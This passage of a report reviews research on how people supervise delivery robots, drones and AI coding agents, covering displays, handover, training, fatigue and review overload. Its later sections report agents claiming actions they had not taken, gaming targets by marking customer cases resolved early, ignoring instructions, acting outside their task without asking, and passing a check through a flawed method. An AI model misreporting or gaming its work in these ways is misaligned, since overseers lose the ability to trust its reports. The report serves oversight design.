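The grocery company could run this test in a simulator by hiding a closure from the supervisor who approves crossings. The team would pass if a colleague told her before a robot reached the street. Trainers also use such surprises to make teams more adaptable. A team may fail the test because it lacks skill, or pass by luck, so the company would learn more if it also froze the simulation to ask the team questions.

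### Showing who has taken which case

In Gao, Cummings and Solovey's first experiment, divisional teams often sent two vehicles to the same contact. In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether better displays would help, using 24 three-person teams of students. Each person again supervised one vehicle of each type. Contacts appeared regularly for some teams and in bursts for others.

Every team used four versions of the display. The basic version had a chat panel and a button for viewing colleagues' vehicles. A second version also made a contact's icon small and white once someone had sent a vehicle to it. A third listed the contacts that had no vehicle, and a fourth had both the white icons and the list.

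| Display | Average time to complete a contact | Chat messages per session | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 292 seconds | 13.8 | 49.8 |
| White icons | 277 seconds | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List of unclaimed contacts | 262 seconds | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both | 242 seconds | 5.0 | 45.9 |

With both aids, teams completed contacts 17 per cent faster than with the basic display. The effect of the display on completion time was only just significant at the strict threshold Gao and colleagues set (p = 0.007, against 0.008). They found no sign that the aids worked better with one pattern of arrivals than with the other.

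People sent fewer messages mainly because they had less need to announce what they were doing. In the first experiment, contacts waited less time for a vehicle in teams that sent more messages. In the second, teams did best with the display that led to the fewest messages. The amount of talk in a control room is therefore a poor measure of how well the team is keeping track of what is happening.

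White icons reduced duplicated work, while the list alone barely did. Yet teams were faster with the list than with the icons. Gao and colleagues suggest that people used the icons to decide whether to take a contact, and the list to follow overall progress and plan who should do what. This is plausible, but the timings don't confirm it. Shorter journeys account for only about eight of the 50 seconds saved with both aids, and neither the wait for a vehicle nor the time spent on the tasks changed significantly.

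Marking claimed requests would help the grocery company less if its software already sends each request to one person. A list of unanswered requests, with the longest wait at the top, would still help. It should have its own space on the screen, because in the experiment the list covered part of the map, and teams hid it for a fifth of the time on average. Teams that hid it more spent longer checking their colleagues' vehicles.

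### What to copy from a colleague's screen

Bolstad and Endsley found that a team can perform worse when its members can see everything on one another's screens. In their experiment, 18 pairs defended a simulated base. In each pair, an intelligence officer identified approaching aircraft from three sensors that sometimes gave conflicting readings, and an air commander decided which aircraft to shoot down. The two could always talk to each other.

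Six pairs had no shared display. Another six had their monitors side by side, so each person could see the other's whole screen. The remaining six had an "abstracted" display, which added only the information each partner needed, according to an analysis of the two jobs. It showed the officer which aircraft were closest to the base and how reliable each sensor was, and it showed the commander the sensor readings.

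Pairs with full copies earned the fewest points and the most penalties. Pairs with the abstracted display earned about as many points as those with no shared display and had slightly lower penalties, but the overall difference in penalties was not significant. The abstracted display reduced penalties only when the maximum number of aircraft at a time was six or nine. When the maximum was three, neither kind of shared display helped or hurt.

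Full copies did make the partners follow each other's priorities more closely. The commander had requested over half of the aircraft that the officer identified, compared with less than a fifth in the other groups. Bolstad and Endsley attribute the worse performance to the extra information getting in the way when people were busy.

The evidence against full copies is therefore stronger than the evidence for the abstracted display. Both are weaker than the reported statistics imply, because the 162 six-minute trials were analyzed as independent even though they came from only 18 pairs. The experiment also measured points, decisions and talk, but not situation awareness.

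An earlier experiment by Bolstad and Endsley suggests that full copies are better used for training. Pairs did worse while they had the copies, but improved after the researchers took them away, and then outperformed pairs who had worked in the opposite order. The pairs who started with copies had apparently learned how their partner's job worked. A new supervisor could watch a colleague's whole screen on a quiet shift, then use a short summary once she has her own robots.

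Shared displays may also be a useful backup. Gao and colleagues cite a forest fire simulation in which a team display improved awareness and performance, particularly when communication broke down.

### Drone crews with a software pilot

Agents also have information that people need, but may not provide it in time. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) tested this with 30 crews who photographed targets from a simulated drone. Each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who communicated by text. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

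The navigator and photographer were always human participants. In ten crews, the pilot was a program built on a model of human thinking. In another ten, the pilot was a human novice, and in the last ten, a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and offering information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. Crews lost points for mistakes and delays, so higher scores in the table are better.

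| Pilot | Crew's mission score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets | Status updates per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 293 | 608 | 820 | 14.9 |
| Novice | 249 | 765 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Trained experimenter | 398 | 854 | 939 | 25.5 |

The program was the worst pilot, and its crews handled targets the least efficiently. Their mission scores did not differ significantly from those of the novices' crews but fell between the first mission and the last. Only the crews with the trained experimenter improved.

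Crews with the program gave fewer status updates and more often had to repeat a request. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews relied more on asking for information than on offering it. The program could request what it needed for its own job, but it was poor at anticipating what its teammates would need and when.

The published counts support only part of this conclusion. Crews with a novice pilot asked about one another's status 14 times in the first mission and seven times in the last, perhaps because they had learned to share information without being asked. Crews with the program asked roughly six times in each. They never asked more than the novices' crews did, but they showed no sign of learning to manage with fewer questions.

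Cooke and colleagues also used the surprise test, for example by adding a new target during a mission. Crews with the experimenter had odds of overcoming a surprise about four times as high as crews with a novice, and seven times as high as crews with the program. The difference between crews with a novice and crews with the program was not significant.

Some of the program's problems were technical. It stopped responding in four missions, so the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. People also had to follow message templates because the program could misunderstand abbreviations and spelling mistakes. Today's language models handle far more varied text, but the experiment can't show whether they are also better at judging what a colleague needs to know.

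The most encouraging result came from replacing one novice with the trained experimenter, which raised the crew's average score by 60 per cent. The experimenter also flew better, so communication may not explain the whole difference, but one member who shares information at the right time could plausibly help everyone else.

### Teammate or supervised tool?

Cooke and colleagues wanted their program to be a full teammate rather than a system under supervisory control. Researchers have not drawn a clear line between the two roles. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers and found five types of team that were all called human-AI teams. In one study, a person and an AI system used facial recognition to control entry to a building. In another, two people and an AI system took reconnaissance photographs. Hughes and Habli found the usual definitions too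 abstract to separate a teammate from a "mere tool", and they question whether findings from one type of team apply to another.

The drone experiment gives a practical reason to design an agent as a teammate. When jobs depend on one another, a member that attends only to its own job holds up everyone else. If robot 17 finds a barrier, the supervisors of the robots behind it need to know. A designer who sees the robot as a tool may have it send only its own request for help, while one who sees it as a teammate is more likely to consider who else could use the information.

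The case for treating the robot as a tool rests on responsibility. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that shared norms and accountability restrain people when they depart from a plan, but don't restrain AI agents in the same way. A robot can't be held responsible for a bad crossing, so a supervisor needs the authority to stop it and a reason to check its work. Calling it a colleague could weaken that reason, much as having a reliable partner did in Cymek's experiments.

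People's beliefs about an agent can also affect their work. In an earlier experiment in Cooke's series, some navigators and photographers believed their pilot was software, although it was another participant. They liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload than people who knew the pilot was human, but they planned less and were less efficient at targets. People may put less effort into coordinating with a partner they think is a machine.

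Working with an agent for longer doesn't necessarily make people better at handling its failures. In a later experiment in the series, a trained experimenter secretly played the software pilot for ten missions. Over time, crews overcame more faults in their displays but fewer in the software pilot. This result supports keeping a person in charge of the agent, even if it communicates well.

The grocery company can combine the two approaches. Robot 17 could report a barrier to every supervisor whose robots are heading towards it, as a good colleague would. It should have no authority to approve another robot's crossing, and a named person should remain accountable for each approval. The drone experiments give some support for sharing reports this way. The case for leaving approvals to a named person rests mainly on the argument about responsibility, which performance scores can't settle.

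### Agents that change their plans

Lou and colleagues argue that Endsley's account of team awareness is harder to apply to some AI agents. They call these agents open-ended because the agents can choose and revise their own steps, produce explanations that are hard to verify, and behave differently after an update or a change in their memory. A supervisor's understanding of an agent may therefore be out of date within hours.

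Endsley assumes that people correct their misunderstandings as they communicate. Lou and colleagues warn that repeated exchanges with an open-ended agent may instead make a misunderstanding worse. For example, if an agent gives a fluent but mistaken summary of the road closures and the supervisor bases her next instruction on it, the agent will then use that instruction to make plans based on its own mistake.

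One proposal is to keep Endsley's three levels of situation awareness but add a test of "projection congruence", which is how far a person and an agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals. For example, a supervisor and a route-planning agent might agree that the main street is closed. She expects the groceries to be late, while the agent plans to save time by sending 12 delivery robots past a school as the children leave. Asking both about the next half hour would reveal this disagreement, even though they agree about the closure.

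Lou and colleagues also want researchers to assess the agent, including what information it uses, how it represents the person's intentions and what it predicts will happen. This brings Endsley's framework closer to the distributed account, because part of the awareness being assessed is then in the agent.

Their paper is a commentary with no new data, and it deals with one person and one agent, not a team. The problem is also much smaller for a delivery robot with firm limits than for an agent that can invent new ways to reach a goal. But even the robots may behave differently at barriers after an overnight software update, and the morning shift needs to know about the change before the first robot reaches a barrier.

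### Handover

At a change of shift, the incoming supervisors need to know about any such update, which streets are closed and until when, and which approvals are still in force. They also need to know which cases are open, what their colleagues have already tried, and what is likely to go wrong next. They could come in early, as Bainbridge's manual operators did. A 15-minute overlap would add about 3 per cent to the staff time for an eight-hour shift.

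Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that a structured handover helps. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported a test of a programme called I-PASS at nine North American training programmes in children's medicine. Doctors learned to hand over each patient in a fixed order: how ill the patient was, the main facts of the case, what still needed doing, and what might happen and how to respond. The incoming doctor then summarised what they had heard.

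Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The handovers took about as long as before. The study compared results before and after the change without a control group, so other improvements may have contributed. The programme also included training and a campaign to encourage its use, so the fixed order may explain only part of the drop.

A robot has to hand over to a supervisor much faster. Its message should include the details that any request for help needs, along with what the robot was doing and what it has already tried. If the robot is still moving, the supervisor also needs to know when she will have control. She gets none of this information when an agent fails without asking for help, as the software did in Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiment.

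Both kinds of handover can leave each side thinking the other is in charge. The software can prevent this by keeping a case assigned to its current owner until someone else accepts it. If robot 17 is still stuck between two bins when the night shift ends, it should stay on the night supervisor's list until a named colleague takes it over.

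## How should supervisors be chosen, trained and scheduled?

The colleague who takes over robot 17 must know how to free it and be alert enough to notice if the first attempt makes things worse. The grocery company could hire people who know the city's streets, such as former delivery drivers, or people who have worked with robots before. It must then train them for failures they will rarely see and schedule shifts that let them stay alert.

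### Knowing the work or knowing the machine

The largest dataset on this choice comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which roughly 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session and rated how expert the user seemed at that task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. An accountant who had never written a program could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow.

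Anthropic also used the model to judge whether each session succeeded, and counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for other users. These differences remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, subject and estimated value.

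A programming background mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, and people in other occupations 29 per cent. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond novice level, so a company may not need to hire veterans. A recruit who learns how deliveries work and which streets flood could be nearly as useful as someone who has driven a van there for 20 years.

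The study can't show whether experts are better at catching failures. A session counted as troubled only if the transcript contained signs of a problem, such as an error message or a complaint from the user. If the agent made a plausible mistake that nobody noticed, the session could count as a success. Anthropic also did not know whether the code worked afterwards. The expertise and success ratings overlap too, because correcting the agent raises a user's expertise rating and makes success more likely.

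Experts may have more to check, because each of their instructions set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. The study compared knowledge of the task with a background in programming, but did not measure how well people understood Claude Code itself.

Autonomous vehicle companies recruit for different kinds of experience. Interiano writes that Aurora has retrained some of its vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. According to their letters to Senator Markey, Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing or other in-vehicle jobs, May Mobility strongly prefers experience with autonomous vehicles and a related degree, and Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. None of the companies reports whether these criteria predict good decisions, and in the experiment on remote ships, experienced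 navigators did no better overall than video game players.

### What the Patriot crews had practised

Supervisors who know their work well can still cause an accident if they don't know what the machine will do with a command. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened in the second of the Patriot system's two friendly-fire shootings in Iraq in 2003. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

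After the Patriot shot down a British Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit an American F/A-18.

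Hawley thinks the officer either did not know that the order would make the system fire or forgot under pressure. A grocery supervisor could make a similar mistake by reopening a street on the map to let one robot leave, without realising that this will also release 11 others.

The way the Army trained its crews had made such mistakes more likely. After the 1991 Gulf War, it reduced their experience and training. Instructors focused on certifying people for duty and judged them by whether they followed set procedures correctly. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew that has rehearsed only the steps for shooting down a missile has not practised checking whether the missile is real. Commanders also encouraged crews to trust the system without question, so anyone with doubts would have had to go against both their training and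 their commanders' view.

The board still recommended reprimanding the officer because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew even knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

Other official inquiries support part of his account. In 2005, the US Defense Science Board noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the Patriot's software. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shooting listed several causes, including training, the system's criteria for identifying missiles, the rules for opening fire and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. Better training alone might therefore not have prevented either shooting.

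Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in 1992, so he has some stake in showing that he was right. But his most useful evidence is about what happened after the 2003 accidents. The Army added similar cases to its training and taught crews how to question the system's identifications, but did not make the training much longer. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script, so drilling people on a past accident may prepare them only for that accident.

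Hawley recommends "tough cases" that force trainees to work out when they can trust the system. The grocery company could show a trainee a street that is open on the map but has a barrier at the edge of the camera image. Before the trainee gives any fleet-wide command, the trainer could ask her to predict which robots will move.

### Training a team for surprises

Tough cases can also test how a team works together. In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared three ways to prepare 26 teams for simulated drone missions. In cross-training, members learned one another's jobs. In perturbation training, the researchers restricted how members could interact during training, so the teams had to find new ways to coordinate. For example, a trainer might cut the link between two people so that they have to pass messages through a third. The remaining teams had traditional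 procedural training.

Each team flew nine missions, including three that tested how well it adapted to new situations. Teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the other two groups in two of these tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in the other test and learned significantly more about their teammates' work. Procedurally trained teams adapted least well.

This fits Hawley's criticism of rote drills. It also suggests that knowing a colleague's job does not replace practice in coordinating when the usual method fails. *Knowledge training versus process training* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2007), which appears to be an earlier report on the same experiment, reports that perturbation training helped when workload was high.

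However, the experiment had only about nine teams for each kind of training, so it can't estimate the benefit precisely. It also tested teams in a simulator, not during months of routine work.

The company could use both methods. Cross-training would let a colleague cover for a specialist during a break. For perturbation training, the trainer could disconnect the shift leader's phone just as a simulated fire closes two streets. The team would have to find another way to reach her and learn whether her deputy knew he was in charge.

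### Four quiet hours

Most shifts pass without an emergency. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

People were distracted almost half the time and became less able to stay focused as the session went on. But distracted people did not always perform poorly. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The best performer paid full or divided attention for most of it. The second-best scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He periodically switched his attention back to the task, which was enough to help the automation when needed.

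Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently, but this depends on what they need to notice. Glancing at a screen every few minutes may be enough for a robot that waits at the kerb, but not for one about to drive over a fire hose. The experiment also can't show that switching caused the good scores, since skilled people may have scored well despite being more distracted. Hart's 2010 study of low workload appears to describe the same experiment, so the two do not count as independent evidence.

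Alerts might bring supervisors' attention back at useful moments. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), participants did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but they may not suit people who can concentrate for long periods. A company could therefore let supervisors adjust the alerts, as long as nobody can silence a warning that a robot is in danger.

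Researchers disagree about how much boredom in the laboratory resembles boredom at work. According to Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, the psychologist Hancock blames laboratory boredom on the design of the displays, which also takes away people's sense of control. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes attention more likely to lapse, however good the display is, because it turns an active operator into a monitor. The company should give supervisors more interesting work and more choice if Hancock is right, and will also need breaks and alarms if Warm is.

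### Tired from too much oversight

Supervisors can also tire from having too much to check. In 2026, Boston Consulting Group surveyed almost 1,500 American workers about their use of AI. Those whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported about 12 per cent more mental fatigue. About one in seven AI users said they had experienced "AI brain fry", the firm's term for exhaustion from using or overseeing more AI than a person can cope with.

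The firm advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The survey relied on people's own accounts and can't establish that oversight caused their fatigue, since demanding jobs may involve both more AI and more tiring work. It also doesn't show how many more failures a tired person misses.

Tired supervisors can rest only if there are enough spare staff to do their work. According to Waymo's letter, its assistants can log out whenever they are tired, and the system reassigns their tasks. That is easy in a large pool on a normal day. At the grocery company, though, four supervisors are each busy 75 per cent of the time. If one logs out, the other three have exactly enough time to answer the average number of requests, and the queue keeps growing.

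### Rosters at robotaxi and truck companies

The companies that wrote to Senator Markey schedule their remote staff very differently:

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, by day or night | Lunch and other breaks, all away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, by day | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, plus breaks | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
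| Waymo | 9 hours, by day or night | Staff can log out when tired |

Aurora's staff work three or four of these long shifts in a row, then have three or four days off. The night shifts are a concern. In a 2003 review of industrial accidents and injuries, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker estimated that the risk was about 30 per cent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 27 per cent higher on 12-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. The risk also rose over successive nights, and was about 36 per cent higher on the fourth than on the first.

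An assistant at a desk does different work from someone operating a press, so these percentages may not apply to Aurora. The trucks' fallback manoeuvre also protects them better from a slow assistant than from one who gives bad advice. Longer shifts also have the advantage of needing two handovers a day instead of three. Folkard and Tucker suggested that a 12-hour night with frequent breaks might be safer than an eight-hour night with only one. Aurora didn't say in its letter how many breaks its staff get.

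Among the companies that specify breaks, May Mobility has the most frequent, with 75 minutes between them. Tesla's three breaks would leave an average of almost two hours between them. Even May Mobility's interval is longer than the half hour in which Mackworth's volunteers began to miss signals, but the volunteers were watching for something rare, while remote assistants mostly answer requests. Supervisors who have to spot failures that no robot reports need more frequent breaks.

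Companies also depend on staff to admit that they are tired. May Mobility asks each assistant before every shift whether they are well rested, and a manager assesses them as well. The company does not treat removal for fatigue as disciplinary, and Interiano writes that Aurora forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it. Tesla does not require people to continue if they report symptoms, but its letter warns that working while drowsy may lead to dismissal, which could discourage tired assistants from speaking up.

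### Practice, rotation and planted failures

People can lose a skill they stop using, and rest does not restore it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI agents do the underlying task without AI on a regular basis. They did not test this recommendation, but a 2014 experiment on airline pilots suggests what to practise.

Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills may therefore apply more to judgement than to handling. At the grocery company, half an hour of steering a robot round cones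 would leave out much of what supervisors need to practise. They should also plan a route without the software's suggestion and work out from the raw camera images why a robot has stopped.

Rotation can mean moving people between tasks or between teams. Mackworth's results support giving people breaks from watching. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between doing a task with AI and without it, which would combine rotation with practice.

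Changing who works together can also make teams more adaptable. In Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2006), *Changes in team composition after a break*, teams with new members performed worse for a short time but then became more flexible. *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), which may draw on the same experiment, also found mixed teams more adaptive than teams with a long history together. The company could therefore change its crews from time to time, preferably outside busy periods such as Christmas.

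Planted failures can train supervisors as well as test them. Airport security adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people in laboratory baggage searches missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. If a real failure occurs once a month and the company plants one on every shift, a supervisor gets about 20 times as much practice.

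A few planted failures can't reliably rank supervisors, however. Someone who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate of about 44 to 97 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test should trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to evaluate performance. If pay depended on the score, supervisors might learn to spot the company's tests instead of real failures. The company could keep the results out of pay decisions but still give each person her own, since expecting individual feedback increased effort in the checking experiments.

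All of this takes time away from the queue. With May Mobility's breaks, each person does six hours and 55 minutes of active work in a shift of eight hours and 15 minutes. To keep four supervisors on the queue throughout the shift, the grocery company would need 4.8 people, which rounds up to five. Having five would leave 95 minutes per shift, enough for each supervisor to spend 19 minutes steering a robot by hand, planning a route or handling a simulated failure.

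## Do the findings hold for AI software agents?

Most of the team experiments used robots, drones or other simulated vehicles, so their results may not apply to programmers who supervise AI agents. A delivery robot can only drive, stop, ask for help and unlock its lid, so supervisors can practise for many of its failures in 19 minutes a shift. If the grocery company also used AI agents to maintain the robots' software, each agent could change thousands of files, run programs and start other agents.

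### Open-ended actions

Mackworth's volunteers knew what to look for, a double step of the clock hand, but a programmer whose agent is rewriting the route planner can't list in advance everything that might go wrong.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, made such a list from users' complaints. They searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 about agents that had handled a task in a way the user did not expect. Those posts described 6,623 failures, which fell into 23 types. An AI model did the sorting. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, it was usually right about the failures it found but missed about a third. These are some of the types:

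| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 1.2% |

The shares measure what people post about, not how often each failure happens. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failure types that most of them had encountered were not the types most common in the Reddit posts.

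These failures make neglect time much harder to measure. Olsen and Goodrich's formula depends on knowing when an agent's performance becomes unacceptable. A supervisor can see when a robot has stopped at the kerb, but a software agent that is repeating the same steps or rebuilding something nobody asked for looks as busy as one that is doing well. The case for agreeing plans in advance is also weaker, because agents often depart from them. The company can still limit which files and accounts an agent can reach, but that doesn't determine what the agent should do with the files it is allowed to change.

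Hawley's argument for training people on unfamiliar cases is stronger for software agents, because they can take so many actions that a team can't rehearse every failure. Nobody has tested whether such training helps people who supervise these agents.

People in the survey also tended to rate the more severe of the 23 failure types as harder to notice (the correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61). Failures rated as both severe and hard to notice included taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work that the agent had not done. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the order of individual types is uncertain.

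People who had experienced a failure rated it less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Mittal and colleagues point out that people tend to give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have lived through. Another possible reason is that people can only report failures they noticed, so someone whose agent had exposed a customer's data without their noticing would tick "not experienced".

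Memory is also a poor source of incident reports. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 people to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure, and together they named 14 of the 23 types. After reading short scenarios, participants together recognised all 23. A shift leader who asks "any problems?" at handover will therefore hear about fewer problems than one who reads out a list of examples.

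### Work that takes long to check

A supervisor can tell from a camera image whether a road is closed, but checking an analysis or a program can take as long as doing the work. The result may also look right when the method is wrong.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

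The grocery company could make the same mistake with a new route planner. If an agent tested the planner in only one district that happened to be typical, the average delivery time might be correct, but nobody would know how the planner handled the other districts.

Reading everything an agent did is seldom practical. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

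The laboratory's lead researcher had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so the data are wrong if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn. But the plot can't reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this when it moves data between them shifts every label by one video frame, which still leaves the plot looking plausible.

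These cases show how a failure can get past a check of the output, but not how often it does. The scientists were also running planned tests and examining the results afterwards, with more time and reason to look closely than a programmer with a deadline.

Long checks weaken the case for a shared pool of supervisors. In the earlier example with four supervisors, sharing stopped shortening the wait once it added ten seconds to a 45-second answer, or about 22 per cent. For a half-hour check, that is less than seven minutes, and a colleague who has not followed the agent's work could easily need longer to understand the task. Fixed assignment therefore looks better for software agents than for delivery robots, although no experiment has compared the two.

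Long checks also lower fan-out. A programmer might run 11 agents if each works for half an hour and she spends three minutes checking the result. If she spends half an hour on each check, she can run two.

### Agents that work faster than their supervisors

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines what happens to code review when output rises quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. Programmers there, as at most software companies, submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before it joins the main code. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

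Output per developer doubled after ten months. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
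| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number of them. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number that received written comments from a person rose by about two thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment.

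Those silent approvals show a weakness in the queue models, which assume that people spend the same average time on each answer however long the queue is. When Waymo's backlog grew in San Francisco, cars stood still. At the software company, people could also keep work moving by checking less of it or leaving it to software. Some delay remained, since pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to completion than similar ones. A company that tracks only waiting times could still miss most of the effect of overload.

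Less human review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but their measures miss security holes, failures in service and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also can't reverse a faulty change until someone notices the fault. The AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch, but the study can't separate their contribution.

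The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30 per cent of changes from people who ran fleets of agents. Only about 50 per cent of those people's changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't explain the whole gap.

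### Copies of one model

Human supervisors differ in training, eyesight and mood, so they sometimes catch each other's mistakes, but two agents built on the same AI model may misunderstand an instruction in the same way. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites reviews that call this monoculture risk, because agents that seem independent can fail together.

This strengthens the earlier warning about two checkers who share a blind spot. Suppose two AI reviewers each catch 80 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 88 per cent, and if they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. These correlations are invented, but the company could estimate the real one by giving both reviewers the same set of known faults. It could then repeat the test with a reviewer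 built on a different model and compare the results.

Agents can also develop shared habits by working together. Telukunta and colleagues describe experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 AI agents played coordination games and developed collective biases that no single agent had shown. A company that tests one agent by itself could miss such a bias.

An advantage of similar failures is that a supervisor can correct them together. If ten agents have misread the same rule about closed roads, she can correct the rule once, as she can close a street for 12 robots at once. But she has to see that the ten failures are related, and under fixed assignment they may reach several people. None of the team experiments described so far varied how alike the agents' failures were, so the best way to divide agents that fail in similar ways among supervisors is untested.

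### Reports that the agent writes itself

In Skitka's cockpit experiment, participants could compare the automated aid with instruments they knew to be correct. A programmer supervising an AI agent, by contrast, often starts with the agent's summary of its own work.

In about one in ten of the failures in the Reddit posts, the agent reported an action it had not taken. One agent reported that it had properly updated 15 files, but the user learned that it had not done so for one of them. In another type of failure, the agent met a target without achieving the target's purpose. One user measured an agent by how quickly it resolved customers' problems, and the agent marked cases as resolved before the customers had confirmed that they were.

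An agent's false report can mislead the shift leader when a supervisor escalates a case, the next shift at handover, and a second checker who reads the same summary. The hospital study of structured handovers tested reports by doctors who had cared for the patients, so it can't show that a fixed format would make an agent's report accurate. A tidy format might make a false report more convincing.

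Passi and Singh argue that an agent's explanations of its own behavior are a poor substitute for a usable record, because they are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

People who supervise software agents have better independent evidence of what the agent did than many robot supervisors have, because a computer can record every change to a file. One respondent to Mittal and colleagues' survey routinely read the list of actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Mittal and colleagues recommend that the system, not the agent, supply evidence such as screenshots or a short replay. The grocery company could put the changed lines and the test results at the top of the screen and the agent's summary below them. The company should run the tests itself, on a system the agent can't alter.

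### How organisations assign people to agents

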